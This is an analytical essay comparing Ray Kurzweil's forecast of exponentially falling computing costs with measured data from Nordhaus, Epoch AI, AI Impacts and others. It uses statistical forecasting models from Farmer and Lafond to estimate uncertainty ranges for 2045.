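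Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that conclusion on six of the series: storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-holders and fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape, λ:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

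Here y is performance at time t, and α and β set the level and the pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a plain exponential. If λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity when the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero. The best-fitting λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

This appears to support Kurzweil, who had reported the same bend. But Nagy and colleagues also compared the hyperbola with his double exponential and with a two-piece exponential, which grows at one constant rate up to a break and at another after it. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small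 to show which curve was best, and the dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite too uncertain to be useful.

The choice between these curves matters a great deal for forecasting, because the growth rate keeps rising in a double exponential but changes only once, in the past, in a two-piece exponential. Both fit a history of slow growth followed by fast growth, so rejecting a single exponential over 150 years does little to show that the growth rate is still rising. Much of the bend in the long curves also comes from the slow stretch before 1945, where the data are poorest. However, Nagy and colleagues warn that a two-piece curve is likely to predict badly, because a growth rate that can change once can change again.

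These studies are not fully independent. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that Koh and Magee took much of their computing data from Moravec, as Nordhaus did. Moravec had also reported the upward bend. An error in his figures for the early machines could therefore appear in all three studies.

### Not every information technology improves exponentially

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology" was growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked several examples and found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Others had faltered:

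- Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, when chips ran into physical limits. Kurzweil's 2005 book had shown them continuing to climb until 2016, on the basis of an industry forecast.
- The capacity of the main memory chips in computers quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.
- The price of the faster memory used inside processors fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after that.
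- Hard drives became exponentially cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

Muehlhauser and Rieber don't take Kurzweil's sentence literally, since he had discussed exceptions such as clock speed and usually stresses price-performance. Price-performance is a reasonable measure to stress, because buyers care about what they get for their money. Engineers can also make up for a stalled component elsewhere, as they did after 2004 by putting several processors on one chip. But the examples weaken any argument that computing must keep improving just because it is an information technology. Hard drives had improved steadily for three decades before the floods interrupted that progress.

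### What the data support

The well-documented period of fast growth begins in about 1945, six decades before Nordhaus's data end in 2006. Over that time, computation per dollar grew by an average of about 57% a year, doubling every 18 months. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data give a similar average of 19 months between 1940 and 2014. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that processor speed alone improved by more than 50% a year on standard benchmarks from the mid-1980s until about 2004. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and finds that costs kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

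The later start also leaves only two cases as evidence for the law of accelerating returns, which needs rapid growth to survive changes of technology. Two of Kurzweil's four changes of paradigm came too early to count, because relays replaced electromechanical calculators before fast growth was under way, and vacuum tubes replaced relays within a few years of the break. The remaining two are the changes from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. By Nordhaus's account, microprocessors of one basic design then produced all the growth of the three decades before 2006, so that period adds no third case.

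## Has computing kept to the curve since 2001?

The price-performance of computing has kept rising exponentially since Kurzweil published his forecast in 2001, but more slowly than his formula requires. By 2023 it was about six years behind, according to his own figures. The gap is easy to miss because he now describes the trend as a straight line and has lowered his estimate of how much computing a brain does.

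### Kurzweil's own numbers

The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 4.9 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2005 and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, an increase of about 220,000 times. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, which is about one-twentieth of the predicted increase.

An increase of 11,200 times in 18 years means one doubling every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives elsewhere in the book. The formula required an average of one every twelve months. Over 18 years, the difference amounts to more than four doublings.

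Price-performance is also below the level the formula predicts. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview with a venture capital firm, Kurzweil put the latest machine on his chart at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The formula gives about 80 times as much for 2023, or about 50 times as much after adjusting for inflation, since it uses dollars from around 2000. Without that adjustment, the formula reached 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017. In another talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he mentioned a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second, a level the formula reached by the end of 2018.

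Kurzweil's description of the curve has changed. In 2001 he stressed its upward bend. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he still wrote that "doubly exponential growth" had held steady for 110 years, and extended the chart to 2008. But in a 2023 talk, published as *Ray Kurzweil Q&A* (2024), he said he had projected a straight line forty years earlier and that computing was "exactly where it should be".

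A straight line fits Kurzweil's later data fairly well. Price-performance on his chart doubled about every 19 months between 1939 and 2023, and only a little faster, every 16 months, since 2005. Someone extending the long-run average in 2005 would have slightly underestimated progress. But the dates in the appendix came from a different forecast.

Kurzweil's claim in the 2024 book to be "on schedule" also benefits from a lower target. He cut his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which more than offsets the shortfall in hardware. A thousand dollars did buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023, as the appendix predicted, but only under the new estimate. He told Science Friday that he had assumed an even lower figure, about a trillion (10¹²).

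The forecast growth was too fast, even after adjusting for the formula's assumption that neural-network calculations are 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If Kurzweil's later data covered only ordinary calculations, it would be fair to divide the formula by 100. That gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, close to what he reports, but 4.9 × 10⁸ for 2005, about 24 times less than his later data imply for that year. Dividing by a constant lowers the whole curve without changing its growth rate.

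### Independent estimates

Other researchers found a slowdown well before 2023. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit neural networks, because they offered the cheapest computation on the market. One of its two datasets combined the chips' theoretical peak speeds with their launch prices. The other came from archived lists of the 50 best-value GPUs on Passmark, a benchmarking site. AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of each list to avoid outliers at the top.

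Price-performance was taking 10 to 16 years to rise tenfold on the first measure and about 12 years on the second, compared with about four years over the previous quarter century. The doubling time had lengthened from about 14 months to between three and five years.

Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, was cautious about this result. Sources conflicted, and fixing one error tended to reveal more. She also noticed that the GPUs often looked much cheaper than past trends predicted, even though they were improving more slowly, which suggests that the conversion between old and new measures is unreliable. AI Impacts added that its researchers had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining mistakes probably favor believable results. The slow growth within each dataset is better established than the comparison with earlier decades.

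Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reported a faster rate. Among 33 chips used in notable AI experiments, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Among GPUs in general, it doubled every 2.5 years. Both estimates are for calculations on 32-bit numbers, which had long been standard in consumer software.

Epoch AI's newer series, the source of its 49% annual growth rate, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them. The group still gave that rate on its *Trends in AI* dashboard in November 2026. But growth was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then jumped to roughly a doubling per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

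A single generation of chips can dominate such a short record, but a longer comparison shows a similar rate. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which entered the series in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which over nine years also means a doubling about every 1.7 years.

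| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2005–2023 | projection | 12 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 2005–2023 | best machine available | 16 months |
| AI Impacts | years up to 2017 | cheap GPUs | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 study | 2010–2023 | AI chips, 32-bit numbers | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 series | 2023–2025 | average AI chip sold | 1.7 years |

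None of the measured rates is as fast as the formula, and none of the independent ones is as fast as Kurzweil's.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from number formats. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16, 8 or 4 bits with less precision. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks often work well enough with them. Since about 2016, manufacturers have also added special units for multiplying large grids of such numbers. Epoch AI found that, on average, chips ran about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, 13 times faster with 8-bit integers and 18 times faster with 4-bit integers.

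Moving from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly reconcile Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months with Epoch AI's 2.1 years. Over the 13 years of the 2023 study, a doubling every 2.1 years multiplies price-performance by about 73. The move to 8-bit arithmetic multiplies it by another 13, for a total of about 950, or one doubling every sixteen months. Kurzweil's figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 also roughly matches a calculation for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, using 8-bit numbers. His recent data therefore probably include this gain. The gain is real for AI, but designers can't repeat it for long, because only 4, 2 and 1 bits remain after 8.

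Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids the problem by counting bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score as the original chip.

The result also depends on which chips are counted. Kurzweil plots the best value available, while Epoch AI averages over all the chips that buyers spent money on. At the end of 2025, the average was 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. The best chip, Google's TPU v6e, reached 3.6 × 10¹², a lead equal to more than two years of growth at the current rate. The two measures can also grow at different rates. The average roughly doubled between late 2024 and the end of 2025, but the TPU v6e was already on sale in late 2024, and no chip in the series had clearly overtaken it by the end of 2025.

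Part of Google's advantage comes from how Epoch AI measures cost. Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia sells to outside customers, and its prices include a large profit. If competition removed that profit, price-performance would jump without any improvement in the chips.

If Nvidia's profit margin vanished, price-performance would probably jump by less than some headlines suggest. In the discussion under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay defending Kurzweil's curve, one commenter cited reports that profit made up 80% to 90% of the H100's price and expected a tenfold improvement without it. A former chip designer replied that such figures leave out research costs. In its financial year to January 2024, Nvidia earned an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue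 of $61 billion. Using all of that profit to lower prices would have slightly more than doubled what a dollar bought, a one-time gain equal to about two years of progress.

All these figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. AI training uses perhaps 20% to 70% of the peak, partly because chips wait for data. Epoch AI found that memory capacity and memory speed doubled only about every four years, so the peak figures may overstate how quickly useful computing has become cheaper.

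### Was the slowdown a lull between paradigms?

The 2023 essay argues that recent data mislead forecasters. It says that studies of GPUs capture only the flattening part of one paradigm's S-curve, and that a new paradigm could restore the older, faster trend. The essay adds only one recent chip to Kurzweil's chart, a $270 AMD gaming card, and judges that it fits the trend. The essay's own fitted curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and gives roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

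The card performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023. It can look on course only because the essay's curve was fitted by eye to a chart on which a hundredfold error is a small distance. The discussion also includes a more favorable example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, another gaming card, which could in theory perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second for about $1,600. That is 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, still about 26 times less than the formula gives.

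The essay's forecast doubling time of 0.93 years would have multiplied price-performance about eightfold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold increase. The former chip designer had expected the forecast to fail because successive hundredfold improvements in the cheapest available computing had taken six years from 1997, then nine, then eleven. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months, so by this measure growth had been slowing for two decades.

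A few years of slower growth can't rule out a new paradigm. But the double exponential implied faster growth throughout this period, so anyone who accepts pauses needs another way to calculate the dates.

### Recalculating the dates

Epoch AI's series can be used to redo Kurzweil's calculation with chips that people bought. An 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations, so the end-of-2025 figure of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar equals 1.75 × 10¹¹ 8-bit operations per second per dollar, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000. Using 8-bit numbers fits Kurzweil's assumption of cheap neural-network arithmetic. Using 4-bit numbers would make each date one doubling, or 1.7 years, earlier, and using 16-bit numbers would make it later by the same amount.

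Price-performance has to rise another 57-fold to reach 10¹⁶ cps. That is 5.8 doublings, or ten years at 1.7 years per doubling. Reaching 10²⁶ takes 39 doublings, or 66 years. The table gives approximate dates for different starting points and growth rates, including the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

| Starting point, end of 2025 | Doubling time | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps |
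|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip | 1.4 years | 2034 | 2081 |
| Average chip | 1.7 years | 2036 | 2092 |
| Average chip | 2.3 years | 2039 | 2116 |
| Best chip | 1.7 years | 2034 | 2090 |
| Best chip | 16 months (Kurzweil's rate) | 2032 | 2076 |
| Kurzweil's formula | shrinking | 2023 | 2049 |

The first date is about 9 to 16 years later than under the formula, and the second is about 27 to 67 years later. The second date is also far less certain, because projecting over 39 doublings magnifies any error in the growth rate. There is no good reason to assume that a rate measured over three years will last for 66, so the dates in the last column mainly show how much the original forecast relied on acceleration.

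Kurzweil's lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ cps, makes his prediction for a single brain hold up, but not his prediction for all human brains. The average AI chip has already passed the single-brain target. The target for all human brains falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ cps, but at 1.7 years per doubling this moves the date by only eleven years, from 2092 to 2081. In 2045, $1,000 would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ cps. His argument for that year assumed 10²⁶, about 250 million times as much, and no plausible increase in spending could make up the difference.

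### How have his other predictions fared?

Kurzweil has also made hundreds of predictions about products and daily life, and his record on these depends heavily on who scores them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Together these made up 86% of the predictions. He rated another 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that others often repeat the 86% figure.

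Kurzweil judged some of his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he called this true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also called "most portable computers will not have keyboards" true by counting cameras and music players as computers. In 2005 he had told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) complained that he could always find a sense in which such statements were technically correct.

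Independent scorers have been harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Stuart Armstrong recalls that an earlier assessment found the 2009 predictions about evenly split between right and wrong, which he considered pretty good for a ten-year forecast. For 2019, he divided Kurzweil's predictions into 105 statements and recruited 34 volunteers to judge them. According to Slashdot, the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. The twenty-year forecasts did much worse than the ten-year ones, though it is hard to know how impressive 24% is without comparable 1999 forecasts by other people.

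These scores are weak evidence about the price curve, since a prediction about keyboards or jewelry can fail for reasons unrelated to the cost of computation. But they weaken the argument that readers should trust the curve because its author is usually right.

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, made in 1999, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, has held up better. At the time, many experts thought it would take a century. A 2018 survey of AI researchers still put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. But by May 2022, Kurzweil reports, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. Forecasters moved toward his date for AI in the same years that computing fell behind the curve he had used to support it.

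## How far ahead can a steady technology trend be projected?

Between 2005 and 2023, computation per dollar grew only about a twentieth as much as Kurzweil's formula predicted. That is a bad miss only if technologies usually stay closer to a steady trend over 18 years. Researchers have measured how far they usually stray by making thousands of forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened. By their method, a projection of price-performance from 2026 to 2045 could easily be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, and perhaps by a factor of more than 200, even if the process behind the trend stays the same.

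### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Real costs never fall exactly along a straight line, even on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster needs a model of the departures. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost and μ its average change per year, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The usual method fits a fixed line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a new random disturbance each year. A bad year puts the cost above the line but doesn't affect the next year's cost. Statisticians call this a trend-stationary model. If it is correct and the forecaster knows the slope, a forecast 20 years ahead is as reliable as one for next year.

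In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The average change μ is now the drift, and n(t) is the year's shock. If a shortage doubles the price of processors, the fixed-line model's forecast for 2045 hardly changes, but the random walk's forecast doubles, because in that model the price has no tendency to return to its old path. Later shocks may cancel the doubling or add to it, so the uncertainty grows with each year ahead.

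The two models also differ in where a forecast starts. A fixed-line forecast keeps extending Kurzweil's 2005 formula, however far real computers fall behind it, while a random-walk forecast starts from the latest observation and keeps only the average slope. Recalculating Kurzweil's dates from the chips sold at the end of 2025 follows the random-walk approach.

The best estimate of a random walk's drift is the total change in y divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last observations. Adding machines between them improves the estimate of the size of the shocks, but only a longer record improves the estimate of the drift.

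### Thousands of forecasts from past data

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk model on cost data collected mainly by the Santa Fe Institute. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals, and only four are electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes. Costs fell at very different rates, such as 39% a year for transistors and 2% for milk.

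Farmer and Lafond imitated real forecasting with a method called hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year and calculated the drift from only the five yearly changes before it. They projected the cost forward and compared the result with the actual costs, then moved one year ahead and repeated the process. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Five changes make a very short record, but many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, and a longer window would have left fewer years for testing.

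No single series is long enough to show whether the model is right, so Farmer and Lafond combined forecast errors from different technologies. Because a 30% error would be normal for memory chips but very unusual for milk, they divided each error by K, the typical size (standard deviation) of that technology's yearly shocks, and adjusted for how many years ahead the forecast was. If every technology follows the same kind of random walk, with its own drift and its own K, all the rescaled errors should fall on the same bell-shaped curve.

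The forecast errors matched the model's predictions once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next. To decide how close a match to expect, they simulated many artificial datasets with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of record as the real data, and ran the same procedure on each. The real errors fell within the range the simulations produced.

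### How the error grows

For independent shocks of known size, the expected squared error in y is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which add K² each year. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. This term becomes the larger of the two once the horizon τ is longer than the record m.

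A long record therefore makes a forecast much less uncertain. For a forecast 19 years ahead, future shocks contribute 19 to the sum in brackets. Uncertainty about the drift adds 10 if the record covers 37 yearly changes, 72 if it covers five and 120 if it covers three. Epoch AI's three-year series on AI chips is by itself a poor basis for a projection to 2045.

The real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to precede another of the same kind. Such shocks cancel less often than independent ones. In their model, each year's shock consists of a new disturbance plus a fraction θ of the previous year's disturbance. The expected squared error becomes:

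K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With a long record and a distant horizon, this is close to the simple formula multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63, which makes the multiplier 1.9, because it matched the observed errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years. This choice is the weakest step in the method, since estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging the results gave only 0.25, which predicts errors smaller than the real ones. Still, they adjusted only one number to fit more than 6,000 forecasts, which leaves little room for overfitting.

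Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved about as much as the formula predicts when they lengthened the record from four yearly changes to 16. This suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable, because the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate if those rates had changed often. But they found some evidence that forecasts more than 11 years ahead tend to overestimate progress slightly, though they had much less data at those horizons.

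Even a stable trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, yet Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### A forecast interval for 2045

Farmer and Lafond's dataset has no series for computation per dollar. The closest are for transistors and DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. The transistor series covers 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24.

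From 2026 to 2045, τ is 19, so the central estimate is that y changes by 19 × −0.50 = −9.5. Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, gives a fall of 4.1 powers of ten, which means a dollar would buy about 13,000 times as many transistors. With m = 37 and θ = 0.63, the formula gives a squared error of 53.1 × K². Its square root, the standard deviation, is 7.29 × 0.24 = 1.75, or 0.76 powers of ten. The usual 95% range of two standard deviations therefore extends 1.5 powers of ten on either side of the central estimate.

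The table gives results for both series, assuming that price-performance behaves like the number of transistors or the amount of memory a dollar buys. The last row gives the years in which the top and bottom of the range reach the central estimate's 2045 level.

| | With transistor parameters | With memory-chip parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in cost per year | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Size of yearly shocks, K | 0.24 | 0.38 |
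| Central improvement, 2026–2045 | 13,000 times (4.1 powers of ten) | 5,200 times (3.7 powers of ten) |
| 95% range | 400 to 440,000 times (2.6 to 5.6 powers of ten) | 20 to 1.3 million times (1.3 to 6.1 powers of ten) |
| Arrival of the central 2045 level | 2039 to 2054 | 2037 to 2066 |

If progress were at the bottom of the range, it would reach the projected level nine years late with the transistor parameters and 21 years late with the memory-chip parameters. These delays are longer than the possible gains because a late arrival leaves more time for shocks to accumulate.

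The wider range is probably more realistic. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies usually have larger shocks, and transistors had unusually small shocks for how fast they improved. Nordhaus's figures for computation per dollar also support the wider range. His growth rates for the six periods after 1945 have a standard deviation of about 0.19 a year on the natural logarithmic scale. Shocks as large as those for transistors would produce a spread of only about 0.10 between decades, while those for memory chips would produce about 0.16.

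By this standard, Kurzweil's twentyfold shortfall between 2005 and 2023 was unremarkable. The 95% range for an 18-year forecast extends a factor of about 30 in either direction with the transistor parameters, and about 210 with the memory-chip parameters. The shortfall alone is therefore weak evidence that the trend has broken.

The interval supports his argument for 2045 much less well. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ cps. At the top of the wider range, this would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁰ by 2045, but the 10²⁶ in his argument is about 400,000 times higher. Reaching his 2005 estimate for a single brain, 10¹⁶ cps, requires only a 57-fold improvement, and the chance of that by 2045 is about 95% even with the memory-chip parameters. Epoch AI's slower growth rate, a doubling every 1.7 years, gives a central estimate of about a 2,300-fold improvement,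 which is inside both ranges.

These intervals assume a constant average growth rate, and Kurzweil could object that he expects the rate to rise. But a forecaster would also have to estimate that rise from the data, and the tests for faster-than-exponential growth could not distinguish a rate that keeps rising from one that rose once in the past. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, name overfitting as one of the practices that make technology forecasts unreliable. Adding a bend to the formula may make its forecasts worse even if it fits past data better.

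### Does time or production drive the trend?

In the random walk, costs fall as the years pass. An older rule, Wright's law, makes them fall with cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. It comes from a 1936 study of airplanes. In logarithms, it is:

y = y(0) + ωx

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is negative. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that ω is −0.849 for transistors and −0.680 for memory chips, so each doubling cut the cost of transistors by 44% and of memory chips by 38%.

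Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasting test on 51 of the 53 technologies, comparing Wright's law with the time-based trend, which they call Moore's law. Although they gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have, it was only slightly more accurate. An earlier comparison by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) also found Wright's law slightly more accurate.

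The results are so close because the production of most technologies has itself grown exponentially. Cumulative production is smoother still, since one unusual year makes little difference to the total. If its logarithm rises by a constant amount r each year, Wright's law becomes an exponential trend in time with a drift of ωr. For transistors, r was 0.582, so ωr is −0.494, almost the same as the measured drift of −0.498. We can't tell from the historical record alone whether time or production was responsible for the trend.

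The two laws give different forecasts once production growth changes. The table shows Wright's law forecasts for transistors from 2026 to 2045, using the estimated ω and three assumptions about yearly production.

| Yearly production from 2026 | Growth in cumulative production by 2045 | Improvement in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the old rate | 63,000 times | 12,000 times |
| Grows at half the old rate | 500 times | 200 times |
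| Stops growing | 12 times | 8 times |

The time-based model gives an improvement of about 13,000 times in every row. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a fall in investment could slow the trend even when engineers have not reached a physical limit. Halving the growth rate of production would then be enough to put the improvement below the 95% range for transistors. Kurzweil claims that spending on computation helps to drive progress, so a fall in investment could also slow the trend he forecasts.

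The table probably overstates the danger, because some of the correlation comes from people buying more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to separate the two effects by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the war largely determined demand. They attributed about half the fall in costs to growing experience and half to progress that came with time. If the same split held for transistors, costs would still fall about 300-fold by 2045 with flat production. Applying a result from wartime factories to chips is a big assumption, but the calculation shows how much the projection depends on why costs fall.

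Production can't grow exponentially forever. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their use grew along very similar S-curves. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But these technologies had all finished growing, and a forecaster has no way to confirm that AI chips are at 5% of their eventual spread and not at 50%.

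The time trend and Wright's law give different forecasts for the cost of solar power. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that if solar and wind kept spreading at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Extending the time trend puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with slower deployment gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the choice between the two laws as an open question.

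Forecasters of AI ability face a similar problem. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how the length of task an AI system can complete depends on training compute and better algorithms. They assume that investment in compute also speeds up work on algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

### What the intervals leave out

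Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies contain several breaks at which a technology's trend changed. The researchers did not model these breaks, but the thousands of forecast errors their method had to match include those the breaks caused. The method's forecast intervals therefore allow for breaks of the kind and frequency found in the data, but not for larger or rarer ones.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies may also make forecasting look easier than it is. They left out 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power would not have known to exclude it. The data also come from whatever series earlier researchers had published, and people are more likely to publish a cost curve when it has a clear trend.

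Recent work suggests that progress in electronics is less smooth than the yearly drift implies. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analyzed 1.74 million listings from two distributors of electronic components. They tracked 29 measures of performance and counted a year as a substantial advance if the best products improved by more than about 26%. Of the unbroken runs of such years, 78% lasted only one year. On average, the first year brought 79% of the gain made over the three years starting with an advance. That share is partly a result of the method, since each three-year window starts with a year chosen for its large gain.

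Jumps like these affect a forecast for next year more than one for 2045. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with occasional very large shocks and found that the shocks increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 measures by adding data on the range of products for sale and the competition between manufacturers, but this did not improve on forecasts that used only the past record of the best products.

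A more serious problem for long forecasts is that the parts of a technology's cost may follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. They expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single exponential fitted to the total cost would eventually fall below that floor. Computing could have the same problem, since the memory speed of AI chips has improved much more slowly than their arithmetic speed.

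Baumgärtner and Farmer still use the 2015 method to calculate their ranges, and they report that past forecasts of renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals. But those forecasts cover a period in which the basic process did not change.

The history of computing includes one change too large for any such interval. A forecaster in 1945 using Nordhaus's prewar growth rate of 0.6% a year would have expected almost no improvement in price-performance by 1959, but it rose about 500-fold. For the 95% range to include that result, even with 37 years of data, the typical prewar shock would have had to change costs by about 50% in a year. A random walk fitted to the years since 1945 also gives no indication of whether another change of that size will come, or in which direction.

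## Does a long unbroken record make a trend likelier to continue?

A long record is good evidence against the kinds of failure that would probably have happened already, but almost no evidence about a ceiling the trend has not yet come near. Simple rules of thumb give Kurzweil's trend about an 82% chance of lasting from 2026 to 2045, but this falls to 37% or far lower if a forecaster counts something else.

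### What the record rules out

Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939, so by 2026 the record is 87 years long. Computing price-performance kept growing rapidly through the Second World War, several recessions, the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, as well as the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. The record is unbroken only in the loose sense that rapid growth never stopped, since the pace varied a good deal between decades.

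People who expected the trend to end early were wrong. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) reports that Gordon Moore expected transistor counts to stop doubling around 2015. Modis thought the number of transistors on a processor would increase by less than another factor of eight. The Intel processor he marked as the newest on his chart had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion, though it is a larger chip of a different kind.

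Bayes' rule shows how much this history should count. To compare two hypotheses, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds between them by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the odds don't change. The starting probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the record | Chance of steady growth to 2026 | Probability afterwards |
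|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ends before 2026 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Growth is steady until 2030, then flat | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| Growth is steady through 2045 | 40% | 100% | 67% |

The record raises the probability of growth through 2045 from 40% to 67% only because it rules out an early end to the trend. Growth through 2045 is twice as likely as a stop in 2030 both before and after accounting for the record, and another century of steady past data would not change that ratio.

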